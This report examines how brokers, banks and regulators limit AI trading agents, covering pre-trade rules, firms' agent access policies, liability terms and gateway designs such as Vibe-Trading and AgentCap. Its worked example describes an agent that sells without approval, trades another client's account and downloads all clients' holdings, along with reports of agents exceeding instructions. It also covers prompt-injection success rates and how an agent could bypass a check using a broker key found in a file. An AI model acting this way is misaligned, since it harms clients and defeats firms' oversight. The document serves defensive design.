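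The result was Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. A broker that has access to an exchange, or gives it to customers, must have controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds for the customer or the broker
- reject orders outside set limits on price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates
- block orders that do not meet the legal requirements that apply before an order is entered
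- block orders in securities that the customer may not trade
- restrict access to trading systems to people and accounts that the broker has approved
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades.

Credentials help only with the fifth item. A broker that carefully approved every user but did nothing else would break the rule, so US law has treated access and permission as separate matters for brokers since 2010.

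The rule also requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy the software from a supplier independent of the customer, but it cannot rely on the customer's assurance that the customer's own systems check every order. Under a narrow exception, the broker can assign specific regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows the end customer better, but the broker remains responsible for those checks. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

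A limit that a customer builds into her agent's application would therefore not count towards the broker's duties. She might still want one, because the rule mainly protects the broker and the market. Even if the broker in the example complies in full, the sale without approval (call 1) and the sale from another client's account (call 3) would probably pass every check, because both come from approved accounts and are of ordinary size. The put options (call 4) would pass if the broker has approved the account for options and does not have the client's mandate.

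The sale of 7,000 shares is less certain to be blocked. It is worth $700,000, and a broker that sets its size limits for large institutions might let it through. At least 5,800 of the shares would be sold short, meaning the client does not own them. US rules require the broker to have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow those shares before it accepts the order, but this is seldom difficult for a widely traded stock. The outcome depends on the limits the broker has chosen for this account.

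### Pre-trade controls in the EU

The EU's equivalent is Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6. It covers investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading, where a computer decides such things as whether or when to place an order, at what price or for how many shares, with little or no human intervention. An agent that calculates the 700-share figure and sends the order itself seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether the agent fits if the adviser reviews and confirms each order.

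Under RTS 6, firms must check orders before they reach the market. These pre-trade controls include price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and maximum values and volumes for each order. Firms must also cap the number of messages they send to a trading venue, and limit how many times a strategy can run before the system shuts it off until a designated member of staff restarts it. They also need a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

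RTS 6 also separates access from permission for individual traders. If a firm knows that a trader lacks permission to trade an instrument, its systems must automatically block or cancel the trader's orders in it, even if the trader has logged in properly. The firm may override a block temporarily in exceptional cases, but only after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. If a firm gives clients direct electronic access to a market, their orders must pass through controls that the firm sets, and, as in the US, the clients' own checks cannot replace those controls.

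### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its authorised systems sent orders the firm did not intend. The SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes the failure in detail.

Knight's router split a customer's order (the parent) into smaller child orders and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop when the child orders had filled the parent. The software still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterwards.

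In July 2012 Knight's staff installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg could no longer detect when a parent order was complete, so it kept sending child orders.

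While processing 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted net positions of about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion short in 74 others.

Knight's identity was valid throughout, and the exchanges had no reason to reject its orders. Each child order was small enough to look normal, so a check on order size would have missed the problem. Comparing the child orders with their parent order would have caught it, as would a working limit on the firm's total exposure. Knight had a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool displayed positions after the trades had happened, and a person had to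 notice them.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and a "Power Peg disabled" error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused more orders to trigger Power Peg.

The SEC found that Knight had violated the Market Access Rule, in its first enforcement case under that rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case is good evidence that a firm with valid access can still send a disastrous stream of orders, and that a recorded limit does little unless software enforces it. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Knight's fault was in fixed code and would have recurred whenever someone set the flag, whereas an agent may handle an instruction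 correctly one day and misread it another.

### What FINRA has said about agents

Rule 3260, Regulation Best Interest, the Market Access Rule and RTS 6 bind the firms they cover. FINRA presents its statements about AI agents as observations. Its oversight report creates no new requirements or interpretations, and firms need not adopt any practices it describes that go beyond existing rules.

FINRA warns that agents may exceed their users' authority or act without human approval, and that their reasoning over many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the process and how to monitor an agent's system access and data handling, track its actions and decisions, and restrict what it can do. These suggestions fit the problem in the example fairly well, but they don't specify which of an agent's orders a person should see or what a restriction should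 contain.

Ruppert adds that FINRA staff have spoken to many firms about agents and seen agents move from discussion into early practical use. He notes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. His post has the same disclaimer as the report.

The binding duty behind these observations comes from Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. If an agent placed the sale of 700 shares without the client's approval, FINRA could use its existing rules to ask who had authorised the trade and how the firm supervised the software that placed it.

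### What the FCA has said about agents

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took a similar approach in *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October 2026, which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the 20 case studies and other examples as illustrative and confirms that they create no new requirements.

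The FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents so that they can monitor and manage them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Firms should also settle who is accountable, how staff escalate problems and which compliance controls apply before they deploy an agent. An inventory that gave only each agent's name and owner would not help much with the five calls. It would also need to record which accounts and tools the agent can reach, and where the rules for those accounts are kept.

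The FCA also warns firms against relying too heavily on human review. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA is concerned manual checks can give false comfort and become a box-ticking exercise. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that deployed AI tools before they had clear governance, and then had no clear way to challenge decisions when risks emerged.

Few AI agents in UK finance seem to be trading on their own yet. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms in 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, though these firms are not a representative sample of the sector. But *The Mills Review*, the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, finds that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take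 them, and predicts that consumers will soon have their own agents. It also cautions against rushing to write rules.

In November the FCA published a separate page of expectations, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which also covers customers' own agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what consents exist and what the agent is allowed to do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities would follow. The FCA has not settled how firms should establish any of this. Legal 500 reports that in October the FCA said it would work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority.

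## How brokers and banks limit outside AI agents

Brokers and banks decided how to treat customers' own agents without waiting for such a framework. During 2026, some firms blocked these agents, some let them read accounts, and a few let them trade without asking the customer about each order.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own password | Almost anything the customer can do online | Nobody, unless the firm detects the agent and blocks it |
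| Read-only access | See balances, holdings and transactions | The firm |
| Drafted orders | Read the account and prepare orders, which the customer submits | The broker |
| Separate funded account | Trade in one account, sometimes without approval | The broker confines trading to that account, but approval of each order may depend on the agent |
| Sub-account with caps | Trade within limits on capital, assets and trade size | The platform, using limits the customer sets |

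Most of these services are for people who manage their own money. In the example, the client would connect an agent herself, without the adviser. The broker would still have its own duties under the SEC's Market Access Rule.

### Robinhood's dedicated account

Robinhood (2026) opened its systems to customers' agents on 27 May. A customer connects an agent through Robinhood's MCP server, opens a separate account for it and deposits money there. Robinhood sends a notification whenever the agent trades, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood promises that its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. Robinhood doesn't explain how staff would obtain an instruction that the customer typed into another company's application.

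The separate account limits what the agent can trade, but not what it can read. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions and order history. If a customer deposits $2,000 for the agent and keeps another $300,000 at Robinhood, the agent can trade with only the $2,000, but it can pass details of all $302,000 to the company that provides it. Robinhood warns that the provider's terms then govern the data.

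Robinhood gave agents narrower read access with the credit card it launched on the same day. By default, the agent cannot see the customer's other account information. It gets its own virtual card with a spending limit that only the customer controls, and the customer can also require approval for every purchase.

### Who enforces approval at Robinhood

Robinhood has separate tools for `review_equity_order` and `place_equity_order`, and describes no requirement to call the first before the second. At launch it promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". Customers may also tell their agents to trade without asking, so whether an outside agent seeks approval before trading seems to depend on the agent and the application that runs it.

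Robinhood could enforce approval itself by having the review tool return a one-time code that becomes valid only when the customer confirms the order in Robinhood's app. The tool that places orders would reject any order without a valid code. An agent that didn't ask for approval, or followed a planted instruction not to ask, could not trade.

By late October, Robinhood was also offering its own agents, which customers set up in its app. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals "turned on by default". Customers choose these agents' controls within Robinhood, so the company probably enforces the approvals, although "by default" suggests customers can switch them off. Robinhood does not say whether the setting also covers outside agents, so customers cannot assume that it does.

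It is also unclear which assets Robinhood lets outside agents trade. In June it accepted only "long equities orders" from agents, which means they could buy shares and sell those already in the account, but not sell short. It had promised to add options, cryptocurrency, event contracts and futures. The October product page carries risk warnings about options and cryptocurrency but doesn't list what an agent may trade. Shares are therefore the only asset Robinhood has clearly confirmed for outside agents. A customer who wants to rule out options, as the client in the example does, would need to check the current tool list.

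### Interactive Brokers

Interactive Brokers began with a stricter arrangement. Chmiel (2026) reported in June, in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude, Letting AI Draft Trades*, that clients could connect their accounts to Claude and ask it to prepare trades. Each draft goes to an "AI Instructions" tab on the broker's platform, where the client reviews it and decides whether to submit it. The AI provider never receives the client's password or an API key. A misunderstanding or a planted instruction can still produce a bad draft, but a person has to submit it before it reaches the market.

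Clients can set further permissions in Claude itself. *Talk to Your Portfolio* (Praissman, 2026), a post on the broker's website, describes a screen where a client can permit, prohibit or always allow access to balances, orders and positions. These settings belong to the AI application, so a client who connects another application to the same account has to set its permissions separately, and it may not offer the same choices. The broker enforces the requirement to submit each draft, so it applies to every application connected this way.

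Customers can apply the same distinction to any product of this kind by asking what would happen if the agent sent the same request from different software. A limit set in the original application would no longer apply, but one enforced by the broker would.

By late October Interactive Brokers had gone further. Its *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes Autonomous Trading, a service planned for eligible clients of its companies in the US, UK, Australia and Singapore. The agent trades without approval inside an "AI Partition", a separate part of the client's account. The client funds the partition with cash and cannot move existing shares into it.

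The broker sets several limits on the partition:

- The agent may trade eligible stocks and equity options, but not penny stocks or Canadian stocks.
- It may not borrow money to trade, sell short or buy fractions of a share.
- Orders expire at the end of the day.
- The broker slows the rate at which the agent can submit orders.

Only individual accounts without margin borrowing qualify, which excludes joint, retirement and adviser-managed accounts, so the adviser in the example could not use the service for clients. Before qualifying, a client must also make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, approving each order herself. This gives her some practice with the agent, but she can learn little from ten small trades about how it would behave in a falling market.

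A client can revoke the agent's access at any time, but this does not automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders. A client who sees her agent buying the wrong stock would have to revoke its access and then cancel the remaining orders.

Interactive Brokers also warns that linking an AI provider, including a browser-based agent, gives it "full control of your account, without any controls or limits". This seems to conflict with the partition's limits if the warning covers agents connected through MCP. It fits an agent that logs in through a browser as the client, since the broker would have no reason to confine that agent to the partition.

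### Coinbase and other platforms

According to Finder's comparison, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets customers place an agent in an isolated sub-account and limit its capital, the assets it may trade and the size of each trade. The comparison does not describe how Coinbase applies these limits.

Suppose a customer deposits $5,000, permits only bitcoin and caps each trade at $200. If the agent adds a zero to a $200 purchase, the cap stops the $2,000 order. But the agent could still spend the whole $5,000 in 25 purchases of $200.

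Arrangements at other platforms vary. According to Finder, Webull connects agents to the customer's main brokerage account and describes no separate sub-account in its disclosures. Public asks the customer to approve each agent before it starts. Chmiel reports that IG Australia gave ChatGPT read-only access to its platform in May, so the AI could see positions but not trade.

### The restrictions of October 2026

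In October several large US banks and Schwab announced or confirmed restrictions on outside agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) identifies the launch of Meta's Muse, a personal AI assistant, as the apparent trigger. The banks were mainly concerned about customers sharing their passwords with such assistants.

Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told analysts on 14 October that the firm blocks agents that try to log in as clients. Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, puts Schwab's client assets at $13.3 trillion. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Wurster counted ten to twenty blocked attempts a week by major agents. That is a small number for a firm of this size, though it leaves out any agents Schwab failed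 to detect.

Schwab also plans to let clients connect outside AI models through MCP. The models could check balances and do research, but not move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this limit would come from the permissions Schwab applies, since MCP does not make a connection read-only. The article adds that Schwab intends to stop these connections from initiating transactions, which would presumably rule out trades as well as transfers.

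JPMorgan Chase does not let third parties log in with customers' credentials. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not allow just any outside agent into its systems. Customers can still share balances and other data through open banking providers such as Plaid, which connect financial apps to bank accounts, but these connections do not let an agent transfer money or pay bills. National Law Review reports that the bank has given no timeline for direct access by agents.

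Citi similarly told reporters that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or transact directly on its digital platforms. Some approved open banking providers can offer limited, read-only access.

Bank of America is restricting AI agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who should be liable for payments the agents make, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that it was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account. If that work succeeds, an agent might be able to prepare a payment for the customer to approve.

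Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents from its platforms. A spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents accessing its systems, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which draws on reporting by Reuters and Axios. The block therefore seems to be a precaution.

Wells Fargo changed its contract terms rather than blocking AI agents outright. National Law Review reports that customers may use agents at their own risk from 24 November. In its notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, the bank also reserves the right to block particular AI tools.

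Little public evidence of harm supports these decisions. Axios, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that some agents had contacted bank call centres or seemed to exceed their instructions. According to Gulf News, neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money as a result.

### The banks' reasons and their critics

The banks' argument about authentication is strong for the same reasons NIST objects to shared passwords. National Law Review adds that sharing credentials defeats multi-factor authentication, which is supposed to confirm that the customer is present. A bank also cannot set a lower spending limit for an agent it cannot identify.

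Wurster objected that neither Schwab nor the client can control an agent such as Muse, and that it is unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. Dimon told customers that they accept a "liability transfer" from the bank to themselves when they use outside agents.

Critics suspect that banks also want to protect the cheap deposits they use to fund loans. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could automatically move households' cash to wherever it earns the most. US checking accounts paid about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts paid 3.3% to 5%. A household with $20,000 in checking would earn $20 a year at 0.1%, or $800 at 4%. One estimate cited by National Law Review put the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year.

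Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the estate-planning company Wealth.com, argued in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that banks benefit from the effort that moving money now takes, and that most people would tell an agent to find the best rate if it were that easy. He thinks an agent should not execute transactions unsupervised, because nobody can undo a wire transfer. The banks also have rival products. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* notes that JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, a service that sweeps customers' money between accounts, and that Schwab is rolling out an assistant called Charley.

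Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear of an AI-driven flight of deposits "completely overdone". He said customers can already move their money online quickly to get a higher rate, and many don't. That is true, but the need to remember or compare rates may be stopping them, and an agent could remove that need.

The restrictions are consistent with both explanations. Banks let agents read balances but not move money, and transfers could lead to both costly mistakes and a loss of deposits. The problem with passwords justifies blocking agents that log in as customers, but it does not explain why a bank could not offer a controlled connection for small transfers that the customer approves. Bank of America's talks with AI providers may lead to a similar arrangement. If other banks keep refusing once they can identify agents and limit their payments, the commercial explanation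 will look more plausible.

Even read-only access has an uncertain legal basis in the US. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule that would have required banks to share account data with customers' authorised third parties free of charge. A federal court blocked its enforcement, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review. The definition of a customer's authorised representative is still unsettled, and it could determine whether an AI agent qualifies.

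### Who bears the loss

Brokers and banks have mostly put the risk of an agent's mistakes on the customer. The Citi Online User Agreement, which Citi (2026) updated in November, is unusually explicit. If a customer gives an outside agent her login details, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorised by her, even if it misreads her instructions or exceeds the authority she gave it. The same applies to anyone else who uses those details if they leak. Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent followed her instructions. These terms do not apply to Citi's own AI tools.

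JPMorgan has similar terms, though reports differ on when they take effect. National Law Review gave the date as 1 January 2027, but *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (More, late November) reported that the updated agreement had taken effect on 27 October.

| Firm | Position on losses caused by an outside agent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades, and Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agent | Robinhood |
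| Interactive Brokers | The customer is responsible for every order her account submits | Interactive Brokers |
| Coinbase | The customer takes full responsibility for her trading | Finder |
| Webull | The customer must verify orders, and Webull accepts no liability for AI-directed decisions | Finder |
| Public | The customer must judge whether a strategy suits her and check the instructions before activating an agent | Finder |
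| JPMorgan | The bank can treat the agent's actions as authorised, including mistakes | More |
| Citi | The agent's actions count as authorised, subject to applicable law | Citi |
| Bank of America | Customers who share a password are responsible for what follows | More |
| Wells Fargo | The customer uses an agent at her own risk, and its transactions count as authorised | National Law Review |

TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that PNC and Citizens followed Citi with similar changes. Ally warned customers by email in November that AI services could misunderstand instructions and cause significant losses, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

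These terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection law, which may cover some unauthorised electronic transactions, according to Black Enterprise. National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying when software makes a payment. Investors have less protection. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers customers for up to $500,000 in missing assets if a brokerage firm fails, but Finder says it does not cover an unwanted trade by an agent.

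### The five calls under each arrangement

A separate account may not help with the task in the example, because the broker would block the sale the client wants along with the wrong orders. The holding she wants to reduce is in her main account, where an agent confined to a separate account could not sell it. At Interactive Brokers, she could not move the shares into the partition either.

Even when the money is in the right account, the agent can lose it while obeying every limit. Suppose a customer deposits $10,000 and the agent spends it all on one stock, which then falls by 40%. She loses $4,000 on a trade that the broker had no reason to refuse.

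The final table assumes that the broker in the example offers each arrangement to the adviser's agent for all 400 clients. The separate accounts and sub-accounts already hold the clients' shares of X and do not allow short selling. The capped version permits only share trades of up to $75,000, because a cap below $70,000 would also block the correct order. In the password arrangement, the agent uses the adviser's password, and the broker has not detected this.

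Under the drafted-order arrangement, each client submits the orders for her own account, so the result depends on how carefully she reads them. By submitting the $70,000 sale, the client would give the approval her mandate requires, but the firm would still need its own second sign-off.

| Call | Adviser's password | Read-only | Drafted orders | Separate account | Sub-account with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
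| 1. Sell 700 shares with no approval | Goes through | Blocked | Waits for the client | Goes through | Goes through |
| 2. Sell 7,000 shares | May go through as a short sale | Blocked | Waits for the client, who may notice the quantity | Blocked, because she owns only 1,200 | Blocked by the holding and the cap |
| 3. Sell 700 shares from another client's account | Goes through | Blocked | Waits for the other client | Goes through | Goes through |
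| 4. Buy put options | Goes through if the account allows options | Blocked | Waits for the client | Depends on which assets the broker permits | Blocked, because only shares are permitted |
| 5. Download every client's holdings | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through if the agent can read every account, as at Robinhood | Goes through unless the broker also limits reading |

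## Checking each order before it is executed

Even a capped sub-account would not stop an agent from making a sale the client has not approved or selling from another client's account. To prevent such sales, someone has to compare each order with the client's mandate and the adviser's task before the broker executes it.

### The steps of a decision

Suppose the firm puts a gateway between its agent and the broker. When the agent tries to sell 700 shares, the gateway takes these steps:

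1. It intercepts the call. The gateway holds the credential for the broker and the agent does not, so the agent can't send the order another way.
2. It identifies the agent and the client. The agent has its own credential for the gateway, and the firm's software recorded the client's account when the adviser opened the task. The gateway does not rely on the account number in the call, which the model chose and may have got wrong.
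3. It turns the call into typed fields, such as account, security, kind of security, side and quantity. Each field accepts only one kind of value, so the gateway refuses a call whose quantity is "about 700".
4. It fetches the facts that the call does not contain. The broker supplies the price, the client's holdings, her open orders and her earlier sales that day. The firm's records supply the mandate, her approval and any second sign-off.
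5. It applies the rules to the fields and the facts.
6. It allows the order, holds it until someone supplies what is missing, or refuses it.
7. It records the order, the facts it used, the version of the rules, the decision and the broker's reply.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes the enforcement point from the policy decision point, which applies the rules. One program can do both jobs, as the gateway does here.

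The gateway should apply the rules that lead to a refusal before those that lead to a hold. Otherwise it might ask the client to approve an order that it would refuse anyway.

An approval must also apply to one specific order. Shajari suggests attaching a digest, a short code that software calculates from the order's account, security, quantity and other details. If the quantity changes from 700 to 7,000 after the client approves, the code no longer matches and the enforcement point rejects the order. Shajari's prototype does not include this feature.

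### A policy for the example

The firm could write the client's mandate and its own rules as a short policy:

```
Policy for account 0217, version 1
Refuse anything not listed below.

Reading records
  R1  Refuse unless the record belongs to the task's account.

Placing orders
  O1  Refuse unless the order is for the task's account.
  O2  Refuse unless the security is a share.
  O3  Refuse a sale of more shares than the account holds,
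      after subtracting open sell orders.
  O4  Hold until the client approves this account, security,
      side and quantity. Her approval lasts until the end of the day.
  O5  Hold if today's sales of this security, including this order,
      exceed $50,000, until someone other than the adviser signs off.
```

Most of this restates rules the firm already has. O3 is new because the mandate does not mention short selling. The firm should ask the client before adding it. The client also did not say how long her approval lasts. The end-of-day limit in the policy comes from FINRA's rule on time and price.

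The table applies the policy to single orders and one request for records. It assumes a price of $100 and no earlier sales of X that day.

| Request | Approvals on file | Decision | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 700 shares of X | None | Hold | O4 and O5 |
| Sell 700 shares of X | The client's, for 700 | Hold | O5 |
| Sell 700 shares of X | The client's, for 700, and a colleague's sign-off | Allow | |
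| Sell 700 shares of X | The client's, for 590, and a colleague's sign-off | Hold | O4 |
| Sell 400 shares of X | The client's, for 400 | Allow | |
| Sell 7,000 shares of X | None | Refuse | O3 |
| Sell 700 shares of X from another client's account | None | Refuse | O1 |
| Buy put options on X | None | Refuse | O2 |
| Download every client's holdings | None | Refuse | R1 |

The policy stops all five of the wrong calls, but it does not check the agent's arithmetic. If the agent proposes selling 900 shares and the client approves that number without checking it, the order needs only the colleague's sign-off to go through. Sharma and colleagues extract formulas from instructions, and a formula of that kind would catch the error because it would give 700.

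The firm also has to decide which price O5 uses. A sale of 500 shares at $100 each is worth exactly $50,000, so a one-cent rise in the share price would take it over the threshold for sign-off. If the firm adds a 2% margin to the latest quote, the gateway values the sale at $51,000 and holds it. The margin causes some unnecessary holds, but it makes a small price rise less likely to take a sale over the threshold unnoticed.

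### Four places for the check

The firm could instead put these rules in the agent's prompt or in its own software, or ask the broker to apply them.

| Place | What it can see | Whether the agent can avoid it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The adviser's instruction and everything else the model reads | Yes, because the model can ignore or misread it | Whoever writes the prompt, although other text can also influence the model |
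| Agent's own software | The instruction, each tool call and earlier results | Yes, if the agent can run other programs or obtain the credential | The developer, or whoever installs the agent |
| Gateway | Each tool call, plus any records the firm connects to it | Only with another credential or another route to the broker | The firm |
| Broker | Current holdings and every order in the account | Not for orders in that account | The broker |

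Rules in a prompt can reduce the number of orders the gateway has to hold. For example, a model told that the client must approve every trade will probably ask her before it proposes one. But the prompt only affects what the model is likely to output. In Shajari's example, a general-purpose model told to act as a research analyst can still produce a valid order if it has a tool for placing orders.

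*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) measured how often models do what an attacker wants when nothing outside the model checks their calls. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which the agent reads material containing planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, run with its reasoning switched off, carried out the attacker's action in 33% of 949 cases. It might do better at other settings, but even with a lower rate, the firm could not tell in advance which order would break a rule.

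A check in the agent's own software is ordinary code, so the model cannot get an order approved by arguing for it, but the agent may be able to bypass the check. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) presents a framework with this kind of check. The paper warns that if the agent has unrestricted access to the computer's command line under the same login, the firm must also isolate the files, processes and credentials. Otherwise the agent could find the broker's key in a configuration file and send an order directly.

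A gateway on a separate machine avoids this problem if it holds the only credential, as in the proxy that Millstone and colleagues describe. It can also apply one set of rules to several agents. The client's holdings can still change between the check and the trade. Shajari notes that checking just before the order goes out narrows this gap, but closing it requires the broker's cooperation.

Every trade in the account must go through the broker, but the broker may not apply the limits the client has set for her agent. For example, it may offer to lend her $100,000 even though she has not allowed the agent to borrow anything. Shajari therefore distinguishes what the account can support from what the agent is allowed to do.

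An agent can also complete some broker checks by itself. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how the broker tastytrade requires a token from a trial run before it accepts an agent's order. The agent requests the token and then uses it within 60 seconds, so the check establishes only that two calls from the same agent match, and no person has to confirm anything. Alpaca's MCP server accepts options orders without a confirmation step, but Alpaca's brokerage system rejects the most dangerous kind, in which a customer sells an option without holding anything to cover it. Changing the agent or its software would not remove that restriction.

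For the firm in the example, a gateway is the best place for the policy, because the firm can connect the gateway to the mandate and the approvals. The broker's own limits should stay in place as a backstop, especially for orders that bypass the gateway.

### Vibe-Trading's account mandate

Vibe-Trading, from the University of Hong Kong, lets an agent research strategies, test them on past prices and, if the user wishes, trade through a broker. The agent can only propose an order. A separate part of the software compares the proposal with a mandate the user granted for that broker connection and decides whether to send it.

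The software checks each order against the mandate, which is tied to an account and covers the instruments the agent may trade, the size of each order, total exposure, borrowing, daily activity and the date the permission expires. It also checks whether someone has halted trading.

The agent cannot widen its mandate based on its own research. Suppose the user permits orders of up to $5,000, and the agent finds a strategy that would have doubled an investment at past prices. The agent can report this to the user, but if it proposes a $20,000 order because of this result, the software blocks the order. This restriction is sensible because an agent that tests hundreds of strategies will probably find some that did well by chance.

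Wu and colleagues also deal with lost replies. If the broker accepts an order but its reply never arrives, a simple program may treat the order as failed and send it again. In the example, that would sell 1,400 shares when the client owns only 1,200. Vibe-Trading marks such an order as unresolved and checks the broker's records before trying again. When connected to Alpaca, it saves an identifier before sending the order so that it can match the two later.

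The researchers ran 74 test cases on the order gate and 126 further checks on authority and record-keeping, and all of them passed. The tests came in pairs that checked whether an order within the mandate reached a test broker and whether the same order was stopped after the user revoked permission or halted trading. Software counted the orders the test broker received.

These tests show that the code did what its designers intended in the cases they chose. They ran in simulation, with the network switched off. The researchers also ran four trials with a real language model, but gave it no tool for reaching a broker. They have therefore not tested whether a model trying to complete a trade could get around the gate.

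In the example, a mandate like this could stop the put options and, with a suitable size limit, the sale of 7,000 shares. The sale of 700 shares without approval would pass, because the mandate's listed contents do not include the client's consent to each trade. The sale from another client's account could also pass if that account's own mandate permits it.

### AgentCap's tokens for single calls

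AgentCap, from Virginia Tech, gives the agent no standing permission to act. The agent has to request a new token for each tool call and declare a purpose. If a policy engine approves the request, it signs a token for that action, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

Adapted to the example, a rule in AgentCap's policy language might look like this:

```
grant sell_shares {
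  action: write
  resource: "account-0217/orders"
  intent: [reduce_holding]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [get_equity_positions]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [security]
}
```

The token would last 30 seconds and work once. Before issuing it, the policy engine checks seven conditions:

- The agent is not in a sandbox, where AgentCap confines it after repeated suspicious behaviour.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
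- The values of protected arguments, here the security, do not come only from untrusted material.
- The declared purpose is on the list for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already has valid tokens for any required earlier steps, here reading the holdings.
- The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions.

The model supplies the purpose, so the check on purpose is fairly weak. An agent selling for the wrong reason can still declare `reduce_holding`. The check on protected arguments is stronger. In a payment, for example, AgentCap rejects a recipient named only in a document the agent has read, but accepts one that the user also named.

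The trust score starts at 0.8 by default, and each suspicious event multiplies it by 0.7. Three such events lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27, at which point AgentCap revokes everything and confines the agent. A refused request counts as a suspicious event, so under the rule above, one refusal would leave the agent below 0.8 and unable to sell. Each normal event raises the score by 1% of its distance to 1, so the agent would need 79 normal events to return to 0.8. A firm whose agent often proposes trades before the client approves them should treat those proposals as holds, or the agent would soon be unable to work.

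Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark with 1,054 attacked cases.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
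| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

The checks greatly reduced successful attacks, and each took less than 0.2 milliseconds. They reduced the number of completed tasks slightly on AgentDojo but considerably on InjecAgent. The researchers ran each condition only once, so repeat runs may not produce exactly zero again. They finalized the AgentDojo policies before running the tests, but wrote them from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. A firm would not have a complete list of what its advisers will ask for.

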